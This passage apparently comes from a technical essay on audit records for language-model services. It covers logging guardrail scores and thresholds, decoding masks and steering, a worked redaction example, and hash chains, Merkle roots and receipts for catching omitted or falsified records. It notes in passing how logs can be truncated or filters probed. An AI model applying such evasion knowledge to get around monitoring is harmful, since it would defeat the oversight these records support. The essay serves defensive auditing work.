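| Intervention | What to record | What an auditor can do with it |
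|---|---|---|
| Mask | Grammar hash, engine version, retained mass Z for each token | Rebuild the mask and reverse the skew |
| Reweighting | Version of the scorer or table, strength, tokens guided, raw and adjusted probabilities | Undo the change |
| Activation steering | Hash of the added vector, strength, layer | Rerun the model without it |
| Guardrail | Version, score, threshold, action, hashes of the text before and after | Rerun the check on the same text |
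| Resampling | Number of discarded attempts and the seed of each | See how many answers the provider rejected |
| Rerouting | Both models, the reason, and any text passed on | Tell which model wrote which part |

An audit record would need to contain a guardrail's threshold along with its score, because the score means little alone. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) explains that, for classifiers in general, operators can change the threshold without retraining the model, so the same score can lead to different actions on different days.

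Every record also needs the sampler settings and the seed, which an auditor would use to rerun the model. If the service streams its answers, the record needs the chunk boundaries too.

### A JSON answer with a redacted phone number

Suppose a company's assistant looks up staff details and answers in JSON. An employee asks for Ana Reyes's number, and the model writes {"name":"Ana Reyes","phone":"2025550142"}. An output check replaces the number, so the employee receives {"name":"Ana Reyes","phone":"[PHONE]"}. Another check, for abusive language, runs on the edited text and passes it.

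The model generated 21 tokens, including one for each digit and one to end the text. Without the mask, it would have started with ordinary prose 60% of the time. Z was therefore 0.40 at the first token and close to 1 at the others.

The provider writes a request record before any check runs and an answer record afterwards, and the employee can read both. Details that only an auditor should see go into a restricted file. A salt is a secret random number that the provider mixes into a text before hashing it.

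| Part | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Request record | Sequence number, time, request number | 32 |
| | Hash of the previous record | 32 |
| | Hash of the manifest | 32 |
| | Salted hash of the employee's message | 32 |
| | Signature | 64 |
| Answer record | Sequence number, time, request number | 32 |
| | Hash of the previous record | 32 |
| | Codes: JSON mask on, no reweighting, phone number redacted, abuse check passed, placeholder shown | 5 |
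| | Salted hash of the delivered text | 32 |
| | Hash of the restricted file | 32 |
| | Signature | 64 |
| Restricted file | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no top-k, seed 8123 | 20 |
| | Hashes of the grammar and the engine's code | 64 |
| | Salted hash of everything the model read | 32 |
| | Phone check: version, score 0.98, threshold 0.80, salted hashes of the text before and after | 104 |
| | Abuse check: version, score 0.01, threshold 0.50, the same hash before and after | 104 |
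| | For each token: its number in the vocabulary, raw probability, adjusted probability, Z | 336 |
| | Three salts | 48 |

The total is 1,097 bytes. Field names would add to that, and writing the hashes as text instead of binary would double their size. The auditor also needs the full context, such as the directory entry the model read, and in a long conversation that context could be far larger than everything in the table.

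With this record, an auditor can rebuild the mask at each of the 21 steps and confirm that it allowed the token chosen. The Z values show that the mask mattered only at the start, where −log Z is 0.92. The auditor can then rerun the phone check, repeat the replacement, and confirm that the result matches the hash of the delivered text. An auditor with access to the weights can also use the seed to check the model's choice of tokens.

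The order of the steps matters. The mask applied to the original text, so the auditor needs the real phone number to rebuild the mask. If the schema had required ten digits in the phone field, the redaction would have broken the format the mask had guaranteed, and the customer's program might have rejected the answer.

The provider has to log the abuse check even though it changed nothing. If the log contained only edited or blocked answers, an hour with the check switched off would look the same as an hour with no abuse. Auditors also need the answers that passed, so they can label a sample and estimate how much abuse the check misses.

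### Detecting missing records

A provider could also leave an answer out of the log. Zhao proves that signing cannot solve this. A provider that redacted every phone number could have the same log as one that also delivered an answer containing a number and never logged that answer. Anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can never safely conclude that the claim of full redaction is supported.

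A hash chain protects existing records, but less reliably at the end of the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted records at ten positions in a 10,000-record log. The chain alone detected the tampering everywhere except at the last record, because no later record contained its hash. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that its own chain accepts an empty or truncated log as valid.

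The provider can fix this by regularly publishing a hash that covers all recent records. Bindschaedler and colleagues group 100 records at a time into a Merkle tree. They hash the records in pairs, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one 32-byte hash, the root, remains. After the provider publishes the root, it cannot change any of the 100 records without detection. A customer needs about seven other hashes to check that a record belongs to the batch.

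Bindschaedler and colleagues published the roots on a public blockchain. With this addition, their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried, as well as attempts to show different histories to different people. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 records on a low-fee network. A service that gives a million answers a day and keeps two records of each would pay about $46 a day, or under $5 with batches of 1,000. A timestamping service or a shared public log may be simpler if everyone involved agrees in advance to trust it.

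Conversations also branch when a user edits an earlier message or asks for another answer. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts, therefore links each exchange to the one it continues instead of storing them all in a single sequence.

Records can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. If the service gives each record a sequence number before trying to write it, these losses show up as gaps in the numbering.

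*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes also checking that every request has exactly one outcome, which is why the example has a separate request record. The service logs each request before any safety check begins, and later logs its outcome as generated, denied or error. If a log has 1,000 requests, 985 generated answers, 12 denials and 2 errors, one outcome is missing, so a provider cannot drop an outcome without leaving a visible gap. The provider could still skip logging a request entirely, or delete a request together with its outcome if it had not yet published a hash covering both.

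Kamimura's proposal is an individual draft with no known outside implementations. It is also designed for refusals, so a redacted answer would count as "generated" unless the provider added its own fields.

To catch a request that the provider never logged, an auditor needs a record written by someone else. In an example of Zhao's, a company's AI agent keeps a signed log of three emails, and the log passes every check, but the company's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four. Such independent records are rare. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for running agents and found that in every one, only the software running the agent wrote its record. According to Zhao, when an experiment in that study planted 28 omissions and fabrications in such records, a hash chain flagged none of them and a separately kept log flagged all 28.

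Customers could keep the independent record for a language model. With each answer, the provider would return a signed receipt with the sequence numbers and hashes of the records for that answer. Auditors could send ordinary-looking requests, as Guo and colleagues propose for checking the model itself, and later ask to see the matching records in a published batch. If the provider had left out 1% of its records at random, checking 300 receipts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record.

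Receipts don't prove that a record is true. A provider could bias the logits but record "no reweighting", and its log would still be complete. Detecting the false entry requires rerunning the generation or using attested software.

### Keeping the withheld text secret

An ordinary hash would not protect Ana Reyes's phone number. The employee knows every character of the original answer except the number's ten digits. There are 10 billion possible numbers, so a computer that tests a billion hashes a second would find the right one in at most ten seconds. A long random salt makes this search impossible in practice.

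The published formats differ on whether to use a salt, a random value included in the hash. Guo and colleagues include one. Kamimura requires a hash of every prompt but not a salt, and instead suggests access controls, rate limits and short retention to deter attempts to guess the prompts.

The original and delivered texts also need different salts. The employee must have the delivered text's salt to check its hash. If the original used the same salt, the employee could test all 10 billion numbers as before.

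The token probabilities can reveal the number even more easily. Someone with the model's weights could compute the probability of each possible first digit, compare each result with the logged value, and then repeat this for the next digit. That takes at most 100 comparisons, although digits with nearly equal probabilities could leave some doubt. The provider should therefore protect these values as carefully as the text itself.

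Deleting the original text would be safer for Ana Reyes, but the auditor would then be unable to rerun the check. Kamimura's draft forbids storing the prompt so that the log does not become a collection of harmful material. This rule makes sense for a log that many people can read, but it makes wrongful refusals very hard to investigate.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full content of each record with its own key. An auditor investigating three records out of a thousand receives three keys and can read only those records. The system derives these keys from a single batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read every record in the batch.

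Encryption also lets a provider delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. The provider destroys the key, which makes the text unreadable but leaves its hash in place. In this system, destroying one record's key is not enough, because the provider could derive it again from the batch key. An independent random key for each record would avoid the problem but use a few more bytes.

### Three published proposals

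In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues proposed an audit trail of changes and approvals, the broadest of the three main proposals. Every event has the same core fields, including a time, the person or program responsible, an event type, identifiers for the model and deployment, and the hashes that link it to the chain. One event type records that a guardrail triggered.

The trail is more useful for tracing the history of a policy than for examining a single answer, because its aim is "not to preserve every low-level knob". The proposal has no specific event for a guardrail that ran and passed an answer. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. But a chain still verifies after its last entries are removed, so replaying it can confirm this only if someone outside has a recent hash.

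Camargo's proposal from August 2026 covers the decoding controls that Ojewale and colleagues mostly leave out. Besides the signed bundle of hashes described at the start, it includes a manifest that covers these controls, the hidden prompt, the retrieval system and activation steering. A signed log records every change to the policies, and authorised reviewers check whether they match what the provider has declared. An auditor could use it to confirm that the public uses the same system that evaluators tested.

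The manifest describes a whole deployment, so it does not show what happened to a particular answer. If the policy applies a stronger bias to some users than to others, the manifest is the same for all of them.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record for each movement of information within an agent, such as from a web page into the model's context or from the context into long-term memory. Each record contains hashes of the input and output, the checks that ran, and their results. It also marks whether each check followed a fixed rule or relied on a model's judgement. An auditor can expect a fixed rule to give the same result again, but a model may not, so it helps to have the model's original prompt and output, which the proposed design also keeps.

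The records were tested on 240 simulated runs, half with planted faults. Checks using the full records detected 98.3% of the faults, compared with 16.7% for checks using only a log of the agent's tool calls. The checks on the full records also identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but this fell to 48.3% without the fields that link each output to its inputs. The records were designed to catch the kinds of faults that were planted, so performance on real failures would probably be lower.

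| | Ojewale and colleagues | Camargo | Shah and Kathrotia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record covers | An event, such as a policy change | A deployment or period | A movement of information in an agent |
| Masks, biases and steering | Main settings only | Hashes of the policies | Not included |
| Checks that passed | No specific event | Not included | Included |
| Effect on token probabilities | Not included | Not included | Not included |
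| Protection if the operator rewrites the log | Optional outside timestamps | Signed change log and attestation | Outside the scope |

The proposals fit together fairly well. Camargo's manifest could identify the policies, the trail from Ojewale and colleagues could show who approved them, and a record like Shah and Kathrotia's could describe each check on each answer. All three would still need the probabilities and Z values to show how much a mask or bias changed an answer.

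### Cost, privacy and exposing the filters

The time and storage that records require are the weakest objection to keeping them. Writing a record took a median of 48 microseconds in tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, and between 12.5 and 82 microseconds in Shah and Kathrotia's. Both formats used a little over 500 bytes per record. For a 500-token answer, the example record would grow to about 8.8 KB. A million such answers a day would take up about 1.6 terabytes over six months, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Storing the contexts could take much more space. Guo and colleagues suggest deleting the detailed data after a set time if nobody has asked for an audit.

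Privacy is a more serious objection, because the restricted files would hold the text that the guardrails removed. If a customer's contract forbids this, the provider could keep only the salted hashes, and the customer could keep the request and the delivered answer. Neither would have the original output, so an auditor could check what the customer received but could not rerun the redaction.

Exposure of the filters is the remaining objection, since scores, thresholds and even action codes would help attackers probe them.

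Tiered access deals with much of this by giving each group only what it needs:

| Reader | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Batch roots and manifest hashes |
| The user | Their own request and answer records |
| The business customer | The same for all its users, and the settings of its own guardrails |
| An independent auditor | Policies, scores, thresholds and token data, with the text of selected answers |

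The auditors' use of the records also needs to be checked. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging every export of evidence so that a later reviewer can see who read what. With tiered access, the public also has to trust an auditor's account of the restricted material, which is a good reason not to let the provider alone choose the auditor.

If a provider has a strong reason not to reveal an intervention to users, it can move the action codes into the restricted file. The answer record would still contain that file's hash, so the provider could not rewrite the file later. With such records, an auditor could have checked Anthropic's estimate of how many requests Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect.
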